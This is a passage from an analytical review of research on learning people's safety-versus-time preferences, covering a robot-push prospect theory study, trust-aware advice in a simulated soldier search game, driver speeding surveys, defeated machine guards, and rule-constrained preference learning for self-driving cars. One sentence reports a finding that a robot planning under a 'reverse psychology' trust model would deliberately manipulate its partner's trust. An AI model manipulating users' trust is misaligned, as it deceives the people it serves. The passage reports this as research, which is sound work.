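In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested ten people on a real robot and varied the probability, as recommended above. Participants held a handle that the robot either pushed towards a target or knocked sideways. A screen showed the chance of a sideways push, which ranged from 10 to 90 percent. Before each movement, participants could relax or brace against the push. Bracing took effort but made a miss less likely.

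Five of the ten participants braced nearly all the time, whatever the probability of a push. The other five braced more often as the risk rose. At a 10 percent risk they typically braced in fewer than 10 percent of trials, and at high risks more than half of them braced more often than the robot pushed. Lin and colleagues think this suggests that people underestimate small probabilities and overestimate large ones, the reverse of what Tversky and Kahneman found.

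Distorted probabilities aren't needed to explain the data, though. A person who judges the odds correctly has no reason to match how often she braces to how often the robot pushes. She should never brace at a 10 percent risk if the effort outweighs the benefit, and she should always brace at 90 percent if doing so is clearly worthwhile. In the units of Lin and colleagues' model, where success is worth 1 and failure −1, the estimated cost of bracing for these five people was between 1.1 and 1.6. With undistorted probabilities, bracing is then worthwhile only when the risk exceeds a threshold between 57 and 78 percent. A noisily rational person with such costs would brace occasionally at 10 percent and almost always at 90 percent.

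Cumulative prospect theory fitted the choices about as well as an ordinary statistical curve with no psychological assumptions. Its estimates of how people perceived probability also changed a good deal when the researchers started the fitting from different values. Lin and colleagues therefore do not claim that the theory applies here. The five who always braced are also a problem for a learning program, because varying the probability is informative only if a person's choice changes somewhere along the range. One participant said afterwards, "I trust myself more than the robot, so I always compensate in advance". Another cared only about succeeding and did not mind the effort.

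## Health against mission time in a simulated search

One of the people who always braced against the robot's push said they trusted themselves more than the machine. Conversely, people can take a risk because a machine they trust recommends it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) built a program that accounts for this while it learns how a person weighs health against time. They tested it in two experiments with 54 students at the University of Michigan.

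Participants played a soldier searching 40 sites per mission for gunmen in a town. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat inside, and a program recommended either sending for an armoured robot or going in without it. Sending for the robot took about 15 seconds and prevented any injury. Going in without it took no extra time but reduced the soldier's health by 5 points if a gunman was inside. The participant made the final decision, then rated their trust in the recommendations on a slider while the mission clock was paused.

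The game had no rule against going in unprotected, so participants had no constraint to waive. Like the factory supervisor, they could trade safety for time, but they saw the chance of harm as a number on the screen, and the harm fell on their own character rather than on other people. In a companion chapter, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) add that the second experiment had threats at 23 of the 40 sites and a limit of 25 minutes. Using the robot at every site would take up 10 of those minutes in waiting, while never using it would mean losing 115 health points.

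### From one risky entry to a weight

The program assumes that the participant's reward at each site is

R = −w_h · h(D, a) − w_c · c(a)

where a is the choice to use the robot or not, D records whether a threat is present, h is the health lost and c is the time lost. The weights w_h and w_c add up to one, so the program only has to learn the health weight, w_h. The program's own reward has the same form, possibly with different weights.

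Suppose an injury and a 15-second wait each count as a loss of 1 before weighting, and w_h is the weight a participant puts on health. Going in unprotected when the chance of a threat is d has an expected loss of w_h × d. Waiting for the robot has a guaranteed loss of 1 − w_h, so going in is better if w_h is below 1/(1 + d). If a participant who never errs goes in when the chance of a threat is 30 percent, her health weight is below about 0.77. If she also goes in at 70 percent, it is below about 0.59. If she waits at either level, her weight is above the figure for that level.

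Unlike the weights in the factory-robot work, these have no unit, but dividing w_h by 1 − w_h gives the number of 15-second waits she would accept to prevent one certain injury. If she goes in at a 30 percent threat, she would wait at most 50 seconds to prevent an injury. If she goes in at 70 percent, she would wait at most about 21 seconds. Because the chance of a threat varies from site to site, her choices can be used to separate how likely harm is from how much she minds it, which was not possible with choices on the factory robot's screen. However, the program assumes that she takes the displayed chance at face value. Someone who treats 70 percent as 59 percent, as Tversky and Kahneman's parameters imply, would go in at a displayed 70 percent with any weight up to 0.63.

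The result also depends on how the designers scale the two losses. If losing 5 health points counted as twice the loss of a 15-second wait, going in at a 70 percent threat would imply a health weight below 0.42. A learned weight of 0.6 therefore doesn't prove that someone cares more about health than about time.

### How advice weakens the evidence

If the participant goes in because the program told her to, her choice reveals less about her weights. Bhat and colleagues represent this with a user model that combines trust with the noisily rational formula. She follows a recommendation outright with a probability equal to her trust, t. Otherwise she thinks for herself, and picks the recommended action with the probability q that the noisily rational formula gives it. So

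P(follows) = t + (1 − t) · q

P(rejects) = (1 − t) · (1 − q)

Suppose a user's trust is 0.8, and the program is trying to tell whether she would choose the recommended action 70 percent of the time unaided or only 30 percent. The first kind of user follows the recommendation with probability 0.94 and the second with probability 0.86, so seeing her follow it barely helps the program tell which kind she is. The probabilities of rejecting it are 0.06 and 0.14, a ratio of 0.3 to 0.7. That ratio is the same at any level of trust below 1, because in this model people reject recommendations only when they think for themselves.

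The table shows how sure a program that started out undecided would be after one choice.

| Trust | After she follows: chance that she is the 70% user | After she rejects: chance that she is the 30% user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 51% | 70% |

At a trust of 0.8, it takes about ten accepted recommendations to shift the odds as much as one rejection.

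In a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the program then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible health weight, and takes the mean weight as its estimate. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0.6 because it considers only weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, all equally likely, and the participant then goes in unprotected at a 70 percent threat. Under the companion chapter's simulation settings, where each loss counts as 10 and the rationality parameter is 1, the estimate falls to 0.47 if she goes in against the program's advice. If she goes in on its advice with a trust of 0.8, the estimate falls only to 0.59.

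To apply this discount, the program models her trust with a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, whose mean is α/(α + β). A successful recommendation adds a fixed amount to α, and a failed one adds a fixed amount to β. If α is 8 and β is 2, mean trust is 0.8. A success that adds 1 to α raises it to 0.82, while a failure that adds 2 to β lowers it to 0.67. The program fits the starting values and the step sizes to each person's slider ratings.

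A recommendation succeeds if following it would have earned the participant at least as much reward as doing the opposite, given what was actually inside. Success therefore also depends on how she weights health and time. If a gunman is inside and the losses of health and time are equal, advice to go in fails for a participant with a health weight of 0.6 but succeeds for one with a weight of 0.4, who would rather be injured than wait.

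This trust model did not fit everyone who played an earlier version of the game. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 houses each and sorted them into three groups. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" changed roughly as the model predicted, while "disbelievers" trusted the system little throughout. The trust of "oscillators" swung too fast for the model to predict well, so a program using the model would often discount their choices by the wrong amount.

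The earlier version also assumed that anyone who rejects a recommendation does the opposite, whatever they would prefer. If that were true, neither following nor rejecting advice would reveal anything about a person's weights. According to *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a robot that uses this assumption in planning will deliberately manipulate its partner's trust. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) report in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* that the newer user model removes that problem as long as the robot and the person have the same values.

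### Did participants defer?

Following the advice could be sensible in this game, because the recommendation program had prior information about the sites that participants lacked. A participant who went in on its advice may have taken the advice as evidence that the building was probably empty. In that case, she would not have been obeying blindly or giving health a low weight, but the model has no term for what people learn from advice.

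The experiments also don't establish that people deferred as much as the model assumes. In the first experiment, participants followed the recommendation at about 36 of the 40 sites, but people who ignored the advice would have matched it just as often if they usually made the same choice on their own. In the companion chapter, Bhat and colleagues say that participants in the second experiment chose very similarly whichever version of the program advised them, because the screen usually showed them enough to decide for themselves. Average trust in one version was 0.42, so the model assumes that participants followed that version's advice without further thought at about two sites in five. If they had, different advice should have produced visibly different choices.

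A study of music listeners gives better evidence that recommendations influence people. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), three recommendation systems of differing accuracy predicted whether listeners would like the next excerpt. The predictions shifted the ratings listeners then gave, and a predicted dislike lowered ratings more when they trusted the system. Song ratings don't affect anyone's safety, but the finding raises the possibility that advice changes what people want as well as what they do, which the soldier game leaves out. A program that assumes fixed weights would have to count such a change as either deference or a lasting preference.

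### Adopting the weights or only predicting from them

Bhat and colleagues compared three versions of the recommendation program. The "non-learner" assumes that the participant has the same weights as the program. The "non-adaptive learner" estimates her weights and uses them to predict her trust and choices, but still bases its advice on its own fixed weights. The "adaptive learner" adopts her estimated weights as its own. Each participant played one mission with each version, and the order varied.

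In the first experiment, with 30 people, the program started with an informed prior, an initial guess at the health weight based on data from the 2022 study. This guess favoured saving health. In the second, with 24 people, the program started with a uniform prior, which treats every health weight as equally likely. The table gives the average results, with asterisks where the three versions differed significantly.

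| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed prior** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the program (1 to 7)* | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uniform prior** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1)* | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
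| Recommendations followed, out of 40* | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the program (1 to 7)* | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance (0 to 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With a good prior, adopting the participant's weights brought no clear gain. The only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it less predictable. The difference could also be due to chance, because they tested seven measures. Even if the versions were equally good, seven independent tests would produce at least one difference this significant about 20 percent of the time.

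When there was no good prior, participants trusted the adaptive learner much more. They also reported a lower workload and less frustration, and rated their own performance higher, but their measured performance did not differ significantly between versions. The University of Michigan's article announcing the study, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), nevertheless credits adaptation with improving team performance.

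Estimating the weights only for prediction made little difference to trust, which averaged 0.45 for the non-adaptive learner and 0.42 for the program that learned nothing. Participants apparently responded to the advice itself, which changed only when the program adopted their weights.

### A reckless starting point

The adaptive learner's large gain in the second experiment depends on the two versions it was compared with. In their 2023 paper on a 12-person study of the same three versions, Bhat and colleagues explain that the uniform prior also set the fixed weights of the two versions that did not adapt. The mean of that prior is a health weight (w_h) of 0.5. When the health and time losses are equal, a program with this weight should advise going in unprotected at any threat level d below 100 percent, because w_h × d is then less than 1 − w_h. The companion chapter confirms this for the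 simulations, where the losses were equal. If the experiment used the same scale, participants were comparing a program that learned to be careful with two that advised going in unprotected, despite the threat of gunmen, to save 15 seconds.

Their preference for the careful one is unsurprising, and it may not have required personal learning. In the first experiment, the non-learner used a fixed weight based on other people's choices and reached an average trust of 0.73. In the second, the adaptive learner learned from each participant and reached 0.65. The experiments had different participants, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a sensible default provides most of the benefit when users largely agree. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were alike, and expect personal learning to matter more in a diverse population.

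Participants in the 12-person study also trusted the adaptive learner most. This may not be independent evidence, because Bhat and colleagues were still collecting data at the time and the later group of 24 may include the same people. The human study in the companion chapter is the second experiment reported again, with identical results.

### The slider that nobody compared

Before each mission, participants moved a slider between saving health and saving time to show how important each was to them. The program estimated the health weight from their choices in the same mission. The study could therefore have directly compared every participant's stated preference with the program's estimate, but Bhat and colleagues report no such comparison in the main paper or the companion chapter.

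The slider is used only to score performance. The score is the percentage of health remaining times the stated weight on health, plus the percentage of time remaining times the stated weight on time. A participant who finishes with 60 percent of her health and 30 percent of her time scores 54 if she set the slider at 80 percent health, but 45 if she set it in the middle. That nine-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst versions in the second experiment. The score is based on objective mission results, but it weights them by each participant's stated preference, which she could change before each mission.

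Someone who sets the slider at 70 percent health and acts accordingly could still have a learned weight other than 0.7. The slider measures how important she considers health in general, while the learned weight depends on how the designers scaled an injury against a wait. But if slider settings are related to behaviour, people who set the slider nearer to health should tend to have higher learned weights for health.

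The same data could be used to test whether the user model discounts deference correctly. Two of the three versions estimated each participant's weights while giving her different advice. If the discount is correct, the two estimates for the same person should roughly agree. If the estimates shifted towards whatever each version recommended, they would reflect the program's influence as well as her preferences.

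### When agreement on values matters less

In the companion chapter, Bhat and colleagues examined whether a program needs to share a user's health weights. They simulated users and programs with many combinations of these weights, in towns where the chance of a threat at each site was 30 or 70 percent. At 70 percent, trust could become very low when a cautious user had a risk-taking program, or the reverse. At 30 percent, trust usually stayed high even if the weights differed.

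The formula for a single site shows why. At a 10 percent threat, going in is better for every user with a health weight below about 0.91, so a program can give nearly everyone the right advice without knowing their weights. As with the equivalence regions in the factory-robot work, a wide range of preferences leads to the same action, so the program also learns very little from a user's choice at such a site.

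Shared weights don't guarantee trust either. When both the simulated user and the program were extremely cautious, trust was generally low, especially where threats were rare. Suppose such a program sends for the armoured robot at every site, and three sites in ten contain a threat. Each recommendation maximises expected reward under the user's own weights, but she judges it by what she finds inside, so seven times in ten she concludes that the wait was unnecessary. If successes and failures count equally, her trust drifts towards 0.3.

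The simulated users followed the same formulas the program used to interpret them, with trust parameters taken from participants in the 2022 study. The experiment with real people had threats at 57.5 percent of sites, which Bhat and colleagues count as high risk. They conclude that shared values matter for trust mainly when the danger is high, but their evidence from real people covers only that one level of danger.

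### Adopting a low weight on health

The case for adopting a user's weights is strongest when the user bears the risk. The University of Michigan's article gives the example of a rehabilitation robot that recommends exercises. Some patients would accept more pain to recover faster, others would prefer the reverse, and both seem entitled to decide. A soldier who risks their own health to finish sooner has a similar claim, though an injury would also affect the team that has to carry on without them. A factory supervisor who waives a rule that protects other workers has a weaker claim.

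The experiments provide almost no evidence about the effect of the program adopting a low weight on health. Their participants leaned towards saving health, and in the second experiment the program probably gained trust by becoming more cautious than its default. In the simulations, adapting made no clear difference to trust for users with a health weight below 0.5, because the default already gave them the risky advice they preferred. The simulations predict that a cautious program would lose the trust of a risk-taking user, but neither experiment tested that pairing.

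A low estimate of a user's health weight may also be wrong, and adopting it can make the error worse. Suppose a participant follows every recommendation automatically, but the program sets her trust at only 0.5. Each time she follows advice to go in, the program's odds that she would go in 70 percent of the time unaided, rather than 30 percent, rise by a factor of 0.85/0.65, or about 1.3. After ten such sites, the program assigns a 94 percent probability to her being the more daring kind of user. An adaptive learner would then lower its estimate of her health weight and recommend going in at more dangerous sites, and she would follow that advice too. A program that used the estimate only for prediction would misjudge her in the same way, but this would not lower the health weight behind its advice.

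A player's circumstances can also produce a low estimate. According to the University of Michigan's article, a player with very little time left may take more risks to finish the mission, although the program assumes that her preferences stay constant. *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) used an online study to learn weights that vary with the state of the mission. In simulation, a program with these weights achieved better trust and performance than one with constant weights. Such a program could avoid assuming that a player who rushed in the last few minutes of one mission will also rush at the start of the next.

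If a system doesn't adopt the user's weight, someone else has to choose one. Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace*, simulate a system that advises construction workers when to rest. The system weighs health against lost working time, and the more its weight favours productivity, the worse a worker's health must become before it recommends a break. An employer who profits from faster work might choose a lower health weight than the workers would. Refusals also mean something different in this model, because a worker follows advice with a probability equal to their trust in the system. Ignoring a recommended break is therefore a sign of distrust, never of low concern for one's own health.

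In the companion chapter, Bhat and colleagues doubt that a program should always fully adopt its user's values, and point out that one person's values may not be the best for the team's task. They are most concerned about extremely cautious users, and suggest looking for a middle ground between full adoption and none. For users who give health little weight, one such compromise would be to set a minimum for the health weight the program learns. The program could still become more cautious for users who want that.

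This would probably reduce the user's trust in the program somewhat. However, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) warns that maximising trust does not always lead to the best performance, and that people who trust a robot too much may fail to step in when it goes wrong. The minimum also restricts the user less in this game than it would with a robot that acts on its own, because she can reject the advice and go in anyway. Before going below the minimum, the program could tell her what her choices imply, for instance that she would not wait more than 21 seconds to prevent an injury, and ask whether she agrees.

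## Speeding and defeated machine guards outside the laboratory

In the soldier game, a player who entered a building unprotected could lose 5 points of health. Drivers who speed and workers who disable machine guards risk real injuries to themselves and other people. The Waterloo participants could waive only rules they had drawn themselves, whereas the law sets speed limits and requires guards on dangerous machines. Drivers and machine operators have no authority to relax these rules, which stay mandatory however many people break them.

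### What drivers condemn and what they admit

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity backed by motoring clubs, surveys drivers every year. Its *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports the answers of 2,699 licensed drivers from a nationally representative panel, all of whom had driven in the previous 30 days.

| Behaviour | Call it very or extremely dangerous | Did it in the past 30 days | Did it regularly or fairly often | Think police are likely to catch it |
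|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 48% | 48% | 13% | 62% |
| Driving 10 mph over the limit on a residential street | 61% | 37% | 7% | 44% |
| Running a light that had just turned red, when the driver could have stopped safely | 78% | 28% | 2% | 49% |

The freeway figures don't prove hypocrisy, because the half who condemn speeding and the half who admit to it could be different people. Two groups are certain to overlap only if their percentages add up to more than 100. For red lights the total is 106, so at least 6 percent of drivers had run one in the past month despite calling it very or extremely dangerous. For reading messages on a phone while driving, 91 percent saw serious danger and 38 percent admitted doing it, so the overlap is at least 29 percent.

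An older edition of the index gives firmer evidence on speeding. According to Claims Journal (2015), 65 percent of drivers called driving 10 mph over the limit on a residential street completely unacceptable, and 44 percent admitted doing so in the past 30 days. At least 9 percent must therefore have done something they called completely unacceptable.

Even these drivers may not have seen a contradiction, because a driver can think that speeding is dangerous when other people do it. The question about danger concerns drivers in general, and 78 percent of the 2025 respondents believed that they drove more safely than others, while 1 percent believed that they drove less safely. Those who rated their own skill highly were also more likely to report speeding on freeways and running red lights. Although 61 percent considered it very or extremely dangerous to exceed the limit by more than 10 mph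 on residential streets, only 47 percent wanted cameras to ticket drivers who did so.

Speeding and red-light running also differ in how often people repeat them. More than half of those who admitted running a red light had done it just once that month, which would fit a slip or one rushed journey, compared with only about one in six of the freeway speeders. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *2024 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (2025) classed between 23 and 27 percent of drivers as "Speeding Drivers" throughout a six-year period. Speeding therefore looks more like a habit, at least for some drivers.

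All of this is self-reported, and Zhang and Steinbach warn that people may deliberately under-report behaviour that others disapprove of. The answers also don't show what the speeders hoped to gain. Some were presumably late, while others may enjoy driving fast or want to keep up with traffic. Obeying the limit doesn't show how much a driver cares about safety, because a fear of fines would have the same effect.

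### Why high speeds save less time than they seem to

A driver who speeds to save time may be wrong about how much she saves. The time saved over a distance D by going at speed V2 instead of V1 is

t = D/V1 − D/V2

Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h cuts a 10 km trip from 15 minutes to 12. Speeding up from 80 to 100 km/h cuts it from 7.5 minutes to 6, which saves half as much time even though the increase in speed is twice as large. Most people overestimate the time saved by speeding up when they are already going fast and underestimate it when they are going slowly, an error known as the time-saving bias. Stockholm University's research project *Mental models of driving and speed* traces the discovery to work that Ola Svenson published in 1970.

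Svenson (2008), in *Decisions among time saving options*, explains the bias by a proportion heuristic, in which people judge the time saved by the percentage increase in speed. Both increases in the example are 25 percent, so the heuristic makes them look equally useful. It can also make people pick the worse of two options. Going from 70 to 110 km/h is a 57 percent increase and saves about 3 minutes over 10 km, while going from 30 to 40 km/h is a 33 percent increase and saves 5 minutes. When Svenson had people choose between plans for saving travel time, the heuristic predicted their wrong choices.

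Peer (2010), in *Exploring the time-saving bias*, found the error both when drivers estimated the time saved and when they estimated how far they could get in a given time. In one simulator experiment, people first drove a set distance at a given speed, then drove it again at whatever speed they thought would save exactly three minutes. The bias still affected the speeds they chose, even though they had experienced how long the first drive took. The right speed is hard to judge because the increase needed grows with the starting speed. On a 10 km trip, saving three minutes takes 50 km/h for someone who started at 40 km/h, but about 133 km/h for someone who started at 80 km/h.

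A program that learned from such choices would make systematic errors. Suppose a driver does 100 km/h on a 10 km road with a limit of 80. She saves 90 seconds, so the program infers that keeping to the limit on this trip is worth at most 90 seconds to her. But if she believed she was saving 3 minutes, her choice shows only that it is worth at most 3 minutes, and the program may underestimate how much she cares about the limit. On a slow street, a driver who refuses to go from 40 to 50 km/h gives up 3 minutes over 10 km. If she thinks she is giving up half that, the program will overestimate how much the limit matters to her.

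The driver may misjudge the danger as well as the time saved. *Different heuristics and same bias* (Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson, 2018) notes that people are known to overestimate how well they can brake after speeding up. On a fast road, both mistakes make speeding look better than it is.

Telling drivers the true saving would correct only one of these mistakes, and might not slow them down. Peer and Solomon (2012), in *Professionally biased*, cite research that links such misestimates to choosing unduly high speeds. This suggests that correcting the estimate would have some effect, but drivers who like to go fast may also exaggerate the time saved to justify their speed, in which case the true number would not slow them down. To find out, researchers would have to show the saving to some drivers but not others and compare their speeds, not just their time estimates. The Waterloo screen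 displayed exact travel times, so its users' choices should be free of this error.

The same arithmetic applies to production. Speeding up a machine from 40 to 50 parts an hour saves 3 minutes on a batch of ten, while speeding one up from 80 to 100 saves 1.5 minutes. *Pace yourself*, a paper on improving such judgments, notes that managers who allocate resources sometimes choose between time-saving options by intuition.

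### How often people defeat machine guards

On many machines, a door separates the operator from the moving tool, and a switch stops the machine when the door opens. In one common design, a metal key on the door fits into the switch as the door closes. An operator can unscrew the key and leave it in the switch so that the machine runs with the door open, which safety engineers call defeating the guard.

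*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports a study of defeated machine guards for Germany's statutory accident insurers. One questionnaire collected general estimates, mostly from safety experts, and another recorded details of defeated guards in actual plants. The full German report, available from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, presents the two sets of results separately.

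The 940 people who answered the general questionnaire in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) estimated that about 37 percent of machine safeguards were defeated, 14 percent permanently and 23 percent temporarily. These figures are opinions, because nobody counted the guards in a random sample of plants. Safety engineers employed by the firms gave a lower estimate of just under a third. They probably know their own machines better than visiting inspectors do, but they also have more reason to play the problem down.

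For the other questionnaire, inspectors examined 202 defeated guards that they had found, or that staff had pointed out to them, on routine visits, so someone had observed each violation. The sample can't show how common defeating is because it contains no intact guards, and it probably includes too few cases of software tampering, which is harder to see. The reasons for defeating the guards are still self-reported. Inspectors were meant to fill in the form with the operator or the firm's safety engineer, but if that was impossible, they could complete it afterwards from their own judgment.

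The guards were easy to defeat. Doing so took about 12 minutes on average and, in about three quarters of cases, required no special tool or key. Most of the machines were fairly modern, with 58 percent dating from 1995 or later. The inspectors recorded 27 accidents and 13 near misses at some of the machines, though the defeated guard did not necessarily cause each one.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that 27 percent of machines had defeated safeguards, 10 percent permanently and 17 percent temporarily. The apparent fall from 37 percent is not evidence of progress, because the earlier figure refers to safeguards in metalworking and the later one to machines in many industries. For wood and metal firms alone, the later estimate was 40 percent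 of machines. Even this doesn't show whether defeating has become more or less common. One machine can have several safeguards, so the share of machines with at least one defeated safeguard will normally be higher than the share of safeguards defeated. Of the respondents, 57 percent believed that defeating had become rarer over the past ten years, and 19 percent believed it had become more common. The respondents came to the survey through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people interested in the subject may be over-represented.

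Collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, have different safeguards for workers to defeat. *Cobots* (Schmitt, 2024), a talk for a German insurer, describes fixed and movable guards as more of a hindrance with these robots, because much of the safety depends on how the control system moves them. An operator in a hurry might raise a speed setting instead of propping open a door, and an inspector looking for missing switches would not see the change. Operators may also be under more pressure to hurry. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia of workplace safety, cites European survey data that associate collaborative robots with more intense work.

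### Why operators do it

The experts who answered the 2006 questionnaire gave their theories of why other people defeat machine guards, and they mostly cited time. Of their reasons, 22 percent concerned saving time or working faster, 14 percent time or performance pressure, and 7 percent higher output. Convenience was also among the most common answers.

When inspectors asked about a particular guard, the answers were more varied. About a quarter named faster work or higher productivity as the benefit of defeating it, and a similar share named a better view of the work. About 9 percent said they could not do the job with the guard in place. Others said they could clear faults more efficiently or set up the machine faster without it. Operators adjusting a tool need to see where it cuts, which they can't do through a closed door with a dirty or badly placed window.

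Operators also rated the danger from the defeated guard much lower than inspectors and safety engineers did, at an average of 2.5 compared with 4.2 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). The report treats the experts' rating as roughly correct and concludes that operators underestimate the risk. That is plausible, but the sample consists of guards that people had chosen to defeat, and operators who thought this was dangerous would more often have left theirs alone. Inspectors may also rate danger higher because of their job.

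The report's explanation is that operators learn from a long run of days without an accident. Suppose a defeated guard causes an accident on one shift in a thousand. After 200 shifts, about 82 percent of operators will not have had one, and they may reasonably feel that the machine is safe. Over 8,000 shifts, roughly a working life, almost every operator would have at least one. The drivers at the yellow light often read the chance of a ticket on the screen, but these operators have to estimate the chance of an accident from experience, which for most of them includes no accidents.

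### Preference, pressure or a badly designed rule

A program that treated a defeated guard as an observed choice would conclude that the operator gives the guard a low weight, often on weak evidence, because in many cases she had no acceptable alternative. The 2006 report found no safe way to do the work with the guard in place on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the machines where people had defeated a guard for automatic operation or set-up. The factory supervisor at the start could compare a 46-second route with a 62-second one, but an operator who can't align a tool through a closed door must either defeat the guard or leave the job undone. Her choice shows only that she wouldn't give up the whole job to keep the guard in place, and many people who care a good deal about safety would do the same.

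The later survey also suggests that a safeguard's design affects how often people defeat it. In the survey, 45 percent of respondents said people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards such as doors, but only 15 percent said this of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in but otherwise don't interfere with the work. The difference would probably be smaller if operators defeated safeguards simply because they did not value safety. Part of it may arise because door switches are easier to defeat, requiring only a screwdriver or a spare key. People most commonly defeated safeguards during fault clearance, set-up and repair, when they need to get close to the machine and watch it move.

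Some operators do seem to want the guard gone for its own sake. Almost a third of those in the 2006 study saw it as harassment and thought the machine needed none. In 69 percent of the cases where people had defeated a guard for a particular task, they did not restore it for automatic operation, although most could have done so quickly. Poor visibility during set-up cannot explain why they left it off for the rest of the day, but low perceived danger could, as could the prospect of having to remove it again the next day. A program that counted each of those days as a fresh decision would overstate the evidence, because the operator chose once and then left the guard off largely out of inertia.

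Employers' influence is harder to measure. In the plants with defeated guards, nearly 60 percent of respondents, and more than 70 percent of operators, said that the firm tolerated the practice. About 14 percent said that the firm or colleagues expected it of them. The report attributes roughly half of these cases to direct expectations from the firm and the rest to pressure from workmates. Tolerance is far more common than instruction, but a manager can also bring about the practice without instructing anyone, by setting a target that only an unguarded machine can meet. Among operators, 83 percent thought that the firm benefited from the defeated guard.

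In the later survey, 51 percent of respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard. Respondents estimated that 33 percent of machines had defeated safeguards in firms that tolerated this at least sometimes, and 23 percent in firms that did not. Of the tolerant firms, 37 percent had had an accident caused by a defeated safeguard, compared with 18 percent of the others. DGUV takes these differences as evidence of managers' huge influence on safety. But some of the difference comes from how the survey identified tolerant firms. It asked whether a superior had known of a defeated safeguard, and superiors have more chances to find out when workers defeat safeguards more often. They are also likely to find out when there is an accident. And if the 23 percent estimate for the stricter firms is roughly right, managers' disapproval is not enough to stop the practice.

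Where pressure does play a part, the seconds a worker saves are worth more to her than the time itself, because they may spare her a reprimand or earn her a bonus. Her choice still reveals how she weighs those consequences against the risk, but a program that records only seconds will attribute the effect of the employer's target to her own indifference to the guard. If the program then uses what it learned to plan for other workers, it will pass the employer's pressure on to them.

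Changing one condition at a time would help to separate the explanations. If operators keep the door shut once it has a clear window, they had objected to its design. If they keep it shut once the firm lowers the hourly target, they had been under pressure from management. A worker who still defeats the guard when she has a good view and enough time probably thinks it is unnecessary, although she may be wrong about the danger. About 13 percent of respondents to the 2006 plant questionnaire asked for a new operating mode, such as one that lets the operator work with the door open while the tool runs at reduced speed and only with her active consent. Such a mode gives her the view she wanted and limits the harm the machine can do to her.

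## Learning preferences while some safety limits stay fixed

Designers can fix some safety rules in advance and have the program learn only which of the permitted options the user likes best, rather than letting every rule be traded off against goals such as saving time. Similarly, a machine with a mode that lets the operator watch her work while the tool turns slowly gives her a choice among ways of working that are all reasonably safe.

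The difference matters once the possible time saving becomes large. The factory-robot method keeps mandatory rules out of its cost formula. Suppose someone included such a rule and gave a closed area a weight of 1,000 seconds, believing that no detour would take that long. The shortcut through the area takes 46 seconds, so its total cost is 1,046. The table shows what the robot does as blocked aisles make the detour longer.

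| Time for the detour | Robot's choice with a penalty of 1,000 seconds | Robot's choice with a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 62 seconds | Detour | Detour |
| 1,000 seconds | Detour | Detour |
| 1,100 seconds | Shortcut through the closed area | Detour |
| No detour exists | Shortcut through the closed area | No delivery |

A larger penalty only raises the time saving needed for the robot to cross. The fixed limit has a disadvantage in the last row, where it prevents the robot from making the delivery.

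### Traffic rules with a score

In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) hold the traffic rules for a self-driving car fixed and learn how its passenger would like it to drive within them. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities such as position and speed change over time. In this language, "always" requires a condition to hold at every moment, "eventually" requires it to hold at some moment, and "until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true.

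The stop-sign rule requires the car to eventually stop before the sign, stay there until the simulation ends, and never reverse. The crossing rule applies while a pedestrian is present and the car has not reached the crossing. The car must then stay behind the crossing until the pedestrian has gone, and keep below a speed limit.

The logic also gives each trip a score, which is positive if the trip follows the rule with room to spare and negative if it breaks it. For a single condition, the score is the margin by which the car meets it, such as 4 metres short of the crossing. If a rule requires two conditions at once, the score is the smaller of the two margins. For "always", the score is the smallest margin at any moment of the trip, and for "eventually" it is the largest.

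To personalise the ranking, the program multiplies each margin by a positive weight before taking the smallest or largest. The weights determine which margins count most while the car follows a rule. They are not delays in seconds, and they don't measure what a passenger would accept in return for breaking the rule. Suppose a simplified rule requires the car to stay behind a crossing and below a speed limit, and a passenger compares three trips.

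| Trip | Distance from the crossing | Speed below the limit | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with a distance weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 m | 1 m/s | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 m | 3 m/s | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 10 m | −0.5 m/s | −0.5 | −0.5 |

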